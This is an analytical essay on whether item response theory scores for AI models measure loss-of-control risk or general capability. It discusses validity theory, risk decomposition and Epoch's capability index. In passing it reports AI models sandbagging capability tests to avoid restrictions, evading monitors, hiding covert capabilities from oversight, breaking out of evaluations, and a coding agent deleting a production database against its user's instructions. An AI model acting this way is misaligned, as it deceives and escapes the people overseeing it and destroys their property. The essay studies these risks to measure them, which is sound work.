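# Do item response theory scores for AI models measure loss-of-control risk or general capability?

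## What an item response theory score is, and what would make it valid

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for scoring tests. An IRT model uses only the pattern of passes and failures to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Psychologists developed the method for people, and adaptive exams such as the SAT depend on it. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied it to AI models, using capability benchmarks (standard sets of questions in mathematics, coding or general knowledge) and, more recently, safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses to help with a harmful request. Each AI model gets a single ability score, usually written θ (theta).

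Suppose an evaluator fits an item response theory (IRT) model to some safety benchmarks and reports a "safety ability" of 1.2 for model A and 0.4 for model B. A company deciding whether to let A run unattended on its servers wants to know whether A is less likely than B to escape human control. That could be why A scored higher, but A might also be more capable and better at recognizing what a trick question is testing, or less capable and refusing whatever it doesn't understand. To choose between these explanations, the company needs to know how the scores are calculated and what evidence would justify reading them as a measure of loss-of-control risk, the risk that an AI system ends up operating outside effective human control with no easy way back.

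### From answers to a number

The raw material is a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each question, or item. A cell holds 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The usual summary of a row is the percentage of passes, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, trace that habit to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and counts all items as equally informative. IRT gives up the second assumption. Its two-parameter logistic version, a common choice, puts the chance that a given model passes a given item at

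P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Theta (θ) is the AI model's ability, and a and b describe the item. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes it half the time, because when θ equals b the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

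On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model at θ = 1 has a σ(1.5), or 82%, chance of passing, and a model at θ = −1 has a σ(−1.5), or 18%, chance. On a harder, less discriminating item with a = 0.5 and b = 1, their chances are 50% and 27%. The more able model's odds of passing are about twenty times the other's on the first item, but less than three times on the second. A pass on the first item is therefore much better evidence of high ability. When estimating θ, the two-parameter model weights each pass in proportion to the item's discrimination, so two models can pass the same number of items and still receive different ability estimates.

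θ, a and b are unknown beforehand, so the fitting software searches for the values that make the observed table most probable. This method assumes that once a model's ability is fixed, its answers to different items are independent, so the probability of the whole table is the product of the probabilities of its cells.

The method can compare models that answered different questions. Suppose model A has seen only items like the first one above and passes 82% of them, while model B has seen only items like the second and passes 50%. A's pass rate is much higher, but solving the formula for θ gives 1 for both models because B's items were harder. The comparison requires item parameters on a common scale, which in practice usually means that some other models have answered items of both kinds. It also requires the formula to hold. If A beats B at mathematics but loses to B at coding, no single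 θ can describe both results, and the comparison will depend on which items the evaluator included.

### What fixes the scale, and what the label adds

The zero and the unit of θ are conventions. If we multiply every ability and difficulty by 100, add 500 to each, and divide every discrimination by 100, the predicted probabilities don't change. The model at θ = 1 now has an ability of 600, the first item has a difficulty of 500 and a discrimination of 0.015, and 0.015 × (600 − 500) is still 1.5. Because these scales fit the data equally well, analysts commonly fix one by giving the abilities in their sample a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

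A θ of 1 then means roughly one standard deviation above the average of the models we tested, on the items we used. If we add new models and refit, a model's θ will change even though the model has not. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter in an online textbook on AI measurement, compares the scale to degrees Celsius, on which 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. In the two-parameter case, distances on the θ scale are less well defined than distances in Celsius. Each item converts a gap in θ into odds at its own rate, a, so the unit depends on the assumed formula rather than on something common to all the items. The ordering of the models is more reliable, provided the formula fits.

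The scale therefore doesn't show how high a model must score to be safe enough. If every model in the sample were dangerous, the average θ would still be near zero, and the best scorer would still have a θ well above zero.

The calculation does not depend on what the scale is called. The arithmetic is the same whether a 1 in the table stands for a solved integral or a refused request. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, coding responses by each benchmark's own scoring rule. For harmful requests, a 1 generally meant a refusal. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, it meant an answer, and on a benchmark of common misconceptions, it meant a truthful reply.

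An evaluator could also reverse the coding by swapping all the ones and zeros and changing the sign of every θ and b. The model would fit equally well, because 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z). Refusal and compliance are therefore opposite ends of the same scale, and a person has to decide which end to call "safe".

So a good fit is weak evidence of what the scores measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to the same textbook says IRT suits AI data because benchmark results are pass-or-fail answers to items of varying difficulty, a structure that is the same whoever takes the test. A set of coding problems copied from the web could fit the formula perfectly and still rank models by how many problems they had memorised.

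In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined factor models, which are close relatives of IRT that explain many benchmark scores by a few hidden variables. Kearns found that the "capabilities" factor models extract are often stand-ins for the size of the AI model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the names they gave their safety dimensions summarize which benchmarks grouped together and are not necessarily validated constructs.

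### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is still the standard account of it. A construct is an attribute that we suppose people have and expect to show in their test performance. Some tests don't need one. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as scores on a block test predict job performance, which is the criterion. Construct validity matters when no available criterion adequately defines the quality being tested. This is true of loss of control, because simulated failures don't adequately define it and waiting for a real one would defeat the purpose of the test.

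Their worked example begins with a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and an ambitious student would sweat at the same news. Further studies have to separate the two explanations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These results are consistent with the anxiety interpretation and count against the ambition one.

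This example relies on a small theory of how anxiety relates to other things, some of them observable. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of relations a nomological network. The more varied the correct predictions derived from the network, the better supported the interpretation of the test score. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone does not show which.

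Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, built a unified theory on a similar idea, that validity belongs to the meaning people attach to scores and to the actions they base on that meaning. A set of refusal items could be a valid basis for estimating how often a chatbot will refuse openly harmful requests, but worthless for predicting whether the same model, working as an autonomous agent, will tamper with its monitoring. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for AI evaluation, adds that a claim needs stronger evidence the wider the conceptual gap between it and the measurement. Accuracy on textbook linear algebra is a modest basis for a claim about "mathematical reasoning", and the gap between chat refusals and the conduct of an agent with server access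 is much wider.

Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity evidence, illustrated here with the supposed "safety ability". Convergent validity would mean that models with a high score also do well on differently built tests of the same property, such as long simulated jobs instead of short questions. Discriminant validity would mean that the score does not closely track measures of other properties, such as mathematical skill. Predictive validity would mean that scores taken today predict how often the same models evade supervision in a separate trial next month. Incremental validity would mean that adding the score to a measure of general capability improves that prediction.

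The last of these is the most demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety score correlates 0.5 with good conduct in the later trial, general capability correlates 0.6 with it, and the two predictors correlate 0.8 with each other. Capability alone then accounts for 36% of the variance in conduct (0.6 squared), and adding the safety score to the regression raises that to only 36.1%. Publishing only the 0.5 correlation would be accurate but misleading, because the safety score adds almost nothing to what capability already predicts.

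Messick describes two ways a score can fail to measure its construct. The test can be too narrow and leave out part of the property (construct underrepresentation), or too broad and pick up something else (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a history exam written in difficult prose also tests reading. IRT practice makes underrepresentation more likely. A test builder who keeps only the items with the highest discrimination gets a precise scale but may discard the unusual items that covered the rest of the property. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity".

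It is harder to say whether general capability counts as irrelevant variance in a loss-of-control score. Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate the minimum share of irrelevant variance in a test. If creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. By the same calculation, at least 64% of the reliable variance in a safety score that correlates 0.8 with capability would be irrelevant, but only if safety is defined as unrelated to capability. That definition seems wrong for loss of control, since a system has to be fairly capable to evade people who are trying to stop it. Messick argues that reading skill in a test is not a defect if the sole aim is to predict a criterion that itself requires reading, but is a defect if the score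 is interpreted as knowledge of the subject. Similarly, a score that largely reflects capability might forecast escapes quite well without measuring anything that a capability benchmark does not.

The capability component of a "safety ability" score may even make models look safer when they have more means to escape, because more capable models have those means and may also pass more of the items.

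Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found this sort of mislabelling in BBQ, a widely reported benchmark that is supposed to test social bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank the models alike. In a typical BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). By contrast, a benchmark of needless refusals correlated more strongly with benchmarks of the same kind than with any group of capability benchmarks, by at least 0.52.

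Scores also reflected the format of the test. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether they used multiple choice, exact-match answers or answers graded by another AI model. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Agreement between two tests with the same format is therefore weaker convergent evidence than it seems.

Validity is separate from reliability, which Jo and Wilson define as a measure's being replicable and consistent. A bathroom scale that shows the same figure every morning is reliable, but it doesn't measure height. Reliability is a problem for AI tests. In Jo and Wilson's experiments with seven small open models, rewording the questions changed estimated accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points. This problem is easier to fix than invalidity, because adding items and varying their wording reduces the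 error. If a score tracks the wrong property, those changes only make it look more exact. The Stanford AIMS Lab calls validity "the hard part" because no purely statistical procedure can certify that a test is valid, although statistical checks on the items can expose an invalid one.

Philosophers of measurement disagree about what validity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts and favors Cronbach and Meehl's network account. The others are Messick's, which Kane refined, and Borsboom's causal account, which requires that the attribute exist and cause the differences in scores. If the causal account is right, even strong correlations between a safety score and other measures would leave open whether anything inside the models corresponds to "safety". On the network account, support for a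 construct can build gradually as its predictions come true. This seems more workable for such a new property, though it requires a theory specific enough to be tested and found wrong.

### How often AI benchmarks come with such evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, drawn from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and arguing that the benchmark's design better captured what users want was enough to count. Of the 445 articles, 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar properties, which can provide convergent evidence, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, which was roughly the closest most came to checking whether the score holds outside the test. Only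 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are approximate because only 46 articles had two reviewers, whose agreement was moderate. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, errors of a few points would not change the overall conclusion.

The findings on definitions bear most directly on safety. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, with "harmlessness" as the example. Cronbach and Meehl had explained why a test cannot be publicly validated when people define what it measures differently. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness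 will convince the first that it does not. Similarly, two evaluators who mean different things by "loss of control" can look at the same θ and the same correlations and still disagree about whether θ measures loss-of-control risk.

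## Loss-of-control risk as something to be measured

Evaluators define "loss of control" differently, mainly in how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, defines it more broadly, covering risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if they can soon regain it.

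*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a real case to show how much such definitions differ. A coding agent wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. This is arguably a loss of control under the Code's wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It is not one under the Safety Report's wording, because people regained control easily. The *Playbook* used the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which required "no clear path to regaining control", and asked whether an incident would count if recovery were possible but very costly. Under the 2026 wording, it would.

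Stix and colleagues propose describing loss of control by degree. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. A "Deviation" causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction, which is how four of the 12 scenarios end. The degrees are meant to combine severity with persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so their chart ranks the scenarios by cost alone and can't represent a failure that does little economic damage but that nobody can stop.

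The evidence an evaluator can collect depends on the definition of loss of control. Deviations already happen, so an evaluator could check this year whether a score predicts them. Nobody has observed the event that the Safety Report describes. A score that predicts deviations such as wiped databases would also predict that event only if the two have similar causes, which is an assumption. From here on, "loss of control" has the Safety Report's narrower sense.

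### Misuse, malfunction and refusal

In misuse, a person wants the harm and an AI system helps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats this separately from harm that a model causes on its own. Its misuse section covers people who might use Anthropic's Claude models to obtain chemical or biological weapons, while its sabotage section covers a model that tampers with an organization's systems or decisions. Anthropic guards against weapons misuse by filtering conversations in real time and vetting the users it exempts from the filters. It guards against sabotage through internal monitoring and audits that look for dangerous goals. The two categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control. The Safety Report discusses that case under loss of control.

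Ordinary malfunctions, such as invented facts and faulty code, are harder to separate from loss of control. The Safety Report says loss of control would require much greater capabilities than today's failures involve, and that a system would have to use them in sophisticated ways against oversight. Stix and colleagues think that a "pure malfunction", with no misaligned goal behind it, could be enough to trigger loss of control once a system has sufficient access and capability. Anthropic likewise counts innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. On these accounts, the difference between an ordinary malfunction and loss of control is whether people can still stop the system afterwards and repair the damage, not what caused the failure.

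Refusing harmful requests is mainly a defense against misuse. A loss of control could begin with a harmless request, such as keeping a server running. Refusing a request to shut down is itself a failure, so refusal would score 0 on a benchmark of shutdown requests even though it scores 1 on a benchmark of harmful requests.

### The argument against a single ability score

If this is what loss of control means, there is an argument that no single ability score can be a measure of the risk. It has three premises:

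Loss-of-control risk is the probability of an event, so it depends on how people deploy and oversee a model as well as on the model itself.

Premise 2: The event requires capability, tendency and opportunity together.

Premise 3: IRT assumes that one underlying trait causes the answers, whereas this risk is composed of its parts.

Premise 1 has good support. The Safety Report lists three features of a deployment that affect the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach (the internet, cloud computing, other software), and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Anthropic says sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. If models routinely did significant technical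 work with very little oversight, sabotage would be highly plausible, and its likelihood would then depend on how often the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them. A model's θ on a fixed set of questions would stay the same if its owner removed the monitoring.

A defender of ability scores can reply that we should hold the deployment fixed. If models A and B would do the same job with the same permissions and monitors, any difference in risk comes from the models. This is right for a fixed deployment, so a score has to come with a stated deployment, but that requirement doesn't rule out a score.

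But holding the deployment fixed is difficult, because a model's capability affects how it is deployed. Anthropic expects that models as capable as its own research scientists would routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight. Stix and colleagues add that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions. A comparison under identical conditions would miss both effects.

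### Capability, tendency and opportunity

Capability is what a model can do, tendency (or propensity) is what it is inclined to do, and opportunity is what its deployment allows. The Safety Report says a loss of control requires all three.

The Code of Practice also has separate lists of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances" and other sources of risk, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. Deception is listed both as a capability and as a propensity (something a model tends to do). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers must therefore look beyond capabilities when they identify risks. But the Code supports only part of premise 2, because it treats each item as a possible source of risk "alone or in combination", so a risk need not involve an item from every list.

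Criminal investigations use the same three-way division, into means, motive and opportunity. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that recent risk reports from Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, frame the danger in these terms. The METR report is its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic's February report makes likelihood depend on similar factors, namely capabilities, dangerous goals, usage and oversight. The argument requires only that a model have a tendency, not a motive. A tendency is a rate of behavior in some range of situations, and we can estimate it without deciding whether the model wants anything.

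The Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, its main subject, from a passive kind in which society relies on AI so heavily that human control weakens. Premise 2 is false of the passive kind, which requires no tendency to evade anyone. Systems that follow a malicious person's instructions and systems that make mistakes also seem to be counterexamples, but they are easier to accommodate if "tendency" covers any disposition to act in ways that undermine control, whatever the reason. On that broad reading, premise 2 is plausible for active loss of control.

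In a toy calculation, the risk that a model escapes control in a deployment is opportunity times tendency times capability. Opportunity is the share of deployments in which the model gets a chance to escape, tendency is the share of those chances on which it tries, and capability is the share of tries that succeed.

| Model | Capability | Tendency | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
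| B | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

A and B are equally capable, but B is four times as risky. A and C are equally risky, but A is four times as capable. A perfect measure of capability would give A and B the same score and C a lower one, while a perfect measure of risk would give A and C the same score and B a higher one.

Huang and colleagues report something similar in real models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed about equally well on their capability tests, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in simulated loss-of-control scenarios. They attribute the gap to how well each model evades monitoring. Evading monitoring is partly a skill, so the gap may reflect both a difference in tendency and a capability that the tests didn't measure.

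The product is exact even if the factors are not independent, because each factor is a proportion of the cases that the previous one leaves. But the result can be wrong if an evaluator measures capability in one test and tendency in another, then multiplies the averages. Suppose half of model C's chances come under weak monitoring, where 40% of tries would succeed, and half under strong monitoring, where none would. Suppose also that C tries on 40% of the weakly monitored chances and never on the others. Its average capability and average tendency are both still 0.2, but its risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, twice the figure in the table. Multiplying averages understates the risk from any model that tries mainly where it is likely to succeed.

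Real risk assessments also need more than one product of factors. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides the harm from misalignment that nobody engineered into three terms: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behavior, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Each term is a product of three factors, supported by claims about how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do and whether the company would stop it in time. The total risk is the sum of these terms, so two models could have the same total for different reasons and need different precautions.

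### A trait that causes answers and a risk composed of parts

Premise 3 depends on a distinction from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. A construct is reflective if it causes its indicators, the things we use to measure it. Proneness to anxiety, for example, is supposed to make people's palms sweat and make them seem tense to others. A construct is formative if its indicators make it up. Socioeconomic status, for example, consists of income, education and occupation. A pay rise improves someone's status, but their status did not cause the pay rise, and the pay rise does not make them better educated.

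Reflective and formative constructs need different tests. Indicators of a reflective construct should correlate because they have a common cause, and a tester can drop one of several good indicators and lose only some precision. The parts of a formative construct may be unrelated, and dropping one, such as income from a socioeconomic status score, changes what the score measures.

IRT is usually interpreted as a reflective model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as a hidden property that explains success across tasks and that is always better to have more of. In the two-parameter formula, raising θ raises the chance of passing each item with positive discrimination. Loss-of-control risk, however, may fall sharply if a company cuts a model's internet access, even though the model's capability and tendency stay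 the same.

If an evaluator nevertheless puts both kinds of item into one test, scoring 1 for completing a hard task and 1 for trying to evade a monitor, model A will beat model C on the tasks and lose to it on the evasion items. Their order will then depend on the mix of items, as it did with mathematics and coding. If 80 of the 100 items are tasks, θ will mostly follow capability. The two-parameter model also estimates θ from a weighted sum of passes, so extra passes of one kind can make up for missing passes of the other, whereas a product is zero whenever either factor is zero.

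An evaluator can use θ as a summary without interpreting it causally, but the summary is reliable only while capability and the tendency to cause harm rise together. If they had done so in every model so far, one number would summarize both well and might even predict incidents. But developers are trying to separate the two by making models more capable and less inclined to cause harm, so the summary could fail on the next model, and nobody could tell this in advance from the old data.

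Another objection is that the parts may themselves be reflective. This seems right for capability, since skill at long technical tasks plausibly causes success on many different items, and IRT is a reasonable way to measure it. It is less clear for tendencies, because too much of a tendency can cause failures as well as too little, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a different formula for them. Opportunity depends on the deployment, so a table with one row per model cannot record it. Premise 3 therefore limits IRT to some of the parts but does not rule it out.

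The argument rules out reading the risk directly off one ability score, but not expressing it as a single number such as 0.02. Someone can measure the parts separately and then combine them, as Huang and colleagues do by multiplying three scores.

### What a low capability score can establish

The best reply to this argument is that capability sets an upper limit on the product. If a model's capability is 0.01, its risk per deployment cannot exceed 0.01, even if every deployment gives it a chance and it tries every time. An evaluator who can show that a model is unable to escape control doesn't need to know whether it would try. That is a great advantage, because tendencies are hard to measure and a model may behave differently when it is being watched.

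Developers' safety policies use capability thresholds for this reason. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for such policies, commits a company to testing for hazardous capabilities and to having strong safeguards in place before its models develop them. The safety argument rests mostly on a model's inability to cause harm until the model nears the threshold, when the company also has to argue about its tendencies and oversight. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster, reported that the company had promised such reports because it expected future models to come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research.

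IRT suits an inability argument well because it places models and tasks on the same scale. If the tasks that an escape would require lie 3 units above a model's θ and have a discrimination of 1.5, the model's chance of passing each one is σ(−4.5), or about 1%. But the evaluator has to know which tasks an escape would require. The Safety Report lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception, situational awareness and autonomous replication, but says experts do not agree on the combination or level that loss of control would require. A low score on general-knowledge questions would be weak evidence about a model's level on any of the seven.

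Low capability can show that a model is safe, but high capability cannot show that it is dangerous, so this reply covers fewer models as they improve. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the claims in Anthropic's February report apply to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so do not extend to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also saturated, so they could no longer measure how capable the models were.

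If a model passes every item on a test, the result cannot support a claim that the model is unable to do something, because that claim needs an upper bound on ability and the test gives only a lower bound. In that case the two-parameter formula has no best estimate of ability, θ, because a higher value always fits slightly better.

Capability is also a poor guide to which of two highly capable models is riskier, though these are the models a company most wants to compare. Raising capability from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the product of capability and tendency by only a tenth. If one of those models tries to escape on 2% of its chances and the other on 0.2%, the difference in tendency alone makes the first about ten times as risky.

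A low success rate also gives less assurance of safety than inability does when a model runs many times. If capability is 0.01, tendency is 0.20 and opportunity is 0.5, the risk per deployment is 0.001. Over 1,000 independent deployments, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Real deployments are not independent, since one obstacle may defeat every copy of a model, and failed attempts may alert people. Anthropic's August report relies on failed attempts being noticed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains Anthropic's argument that a model would probably need many attempts to do serious harm, that monitoring would probably catch at least one, and that the company would then act. This argument is reasonable, but no capability score can confirm it because it depends on oversight.

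The inability argument can fail in a more basic way if the score itself depends on tendency. The Safety Report describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low score could therefore mean that a model cannot do the task or that it is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). An evaluator who has to rule out sandbagging before trusting the score still has to assess the model's tendencies.

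Estimates of a model's tendency toward misalignment also depend on its capabilities. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the most important claim in Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate them. Many of the report's other claims rest on the inference that a kind of misalignment is rare if nobody has seen it. If a model could hide its misconduct, those inferences would fail, and estimates of both its capabilities and its tendencies would become unreliable. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities, citing the agents that broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026.

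Outside reviewers were already relying on other evidence before that summer. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is direct evidence about catastrophes, but it can rule out only high risks. Five weeks without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 3% if the weekly risk were 50%, but 99.5% if it were one in a thousand, which is almost the same as if there were no risk.

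## The general capability factor in benchmark scores

If capability limits how much risk a model can pose, evaluators need a way to measure it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tries to do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number calculated from a model's scores on dozens of benchmarks. Evaluators can also compare any supposed safety score with the ECI, because a safety score that ranks models exactly as the ECI does adds no new information.

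### How the index works

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

This is the two-parameter IRT model with different letters. C_m is the capability of model m (its θ), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. But b stands for a whole benchmark instead of one question, and the formula predicts a percentage score instead of the chance of passing.

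WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145.4, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used whole benchmarks because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty about doubles its weight in the index, even though the questions are the same.

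Few models have scores on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They could still compare models that had no benchmark in common, because other models had scores on several. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88% on the easier and 12% on the harder. By the formula, it is 20 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the second's, so the benchmarks are 40 points apart. An older model that scored 50% on the first and a newer model that scored 50% on the second must also be 40 points apart. The slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many such linking models.

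As with θ, the scale's zero and unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* currently lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch adjusts multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero, and uses a model's best result on each benchmark if it was run at several settings. Epoch requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling are poor evidence of a model's level.

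### How far benchmarks agree

A single number is a fair summary only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on the analysis count 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, but this contradicts its own summary and is probably a slip.)

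Scores on a mathematics benchmark thus correlate almost as strongly with scores on a coding benchmark as with scores on another mathematics benchmark. This pattern is strong convergent evidence that the benchmarks measure a general capability, but only weak discriminant evidence that the mathematics benchmarks measure a separate mathematical ability.

The common scale also predicts performance on other tests. METR's time horizons measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. METR's time horizons are now among the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so repeating this check with the current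 index would be partly circular.

Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates how much of the variation in scores lies along one dimension. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If two tests have the same variance and correlate 0.73, the first component is their sum, with 86.5% of the total variance, and the second is their difference, with 13.5%. If the two tests were uncorrelated, each component would have 50%. The first component's share depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate, so shares from different studies are only roughly comparable.

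In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. Epoch calls this component general capability because its main weights were all positive and fairly even. The share is approximate because Epoch filled in missing scores from those of similar models. Two 2026 papers found larger shares in other samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found one that explained almost 70%, though two smaller factors were also larger than chance would produce.

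Epoch AI compared its remaining components with those that appear in random data of the same shape. Only the second component stood out, and it was borderline. Its weights are positive on tests of computer use and office work and on one based on the factory-building game Factorio, and negative on tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch nicknamed it "Claudiness". The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, because the component reflects a model's relative strengths and weaknesses and is uncorrelated with its general capability.

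Claudiness is a small component, but it could matter for loss of control. If two models have the same ECI, the one that is better at operating computers probably has more of the skills needed to escape than the one that is better at mathematics.

### Date, compute and size

The general factor exists partly because newer models, trained with more computing power, are better at nearly everything. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Two benchmarks can correlate for the same reason if the models tested span many years. In Epoch AI's examples, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores can correlate less with those on other benchmarks.

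Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from models' release dates. In a sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. Krakauer then subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, leaving how much better or worse each model scored than expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively. Release dates therefore inflate the factor but do not fully explain it.

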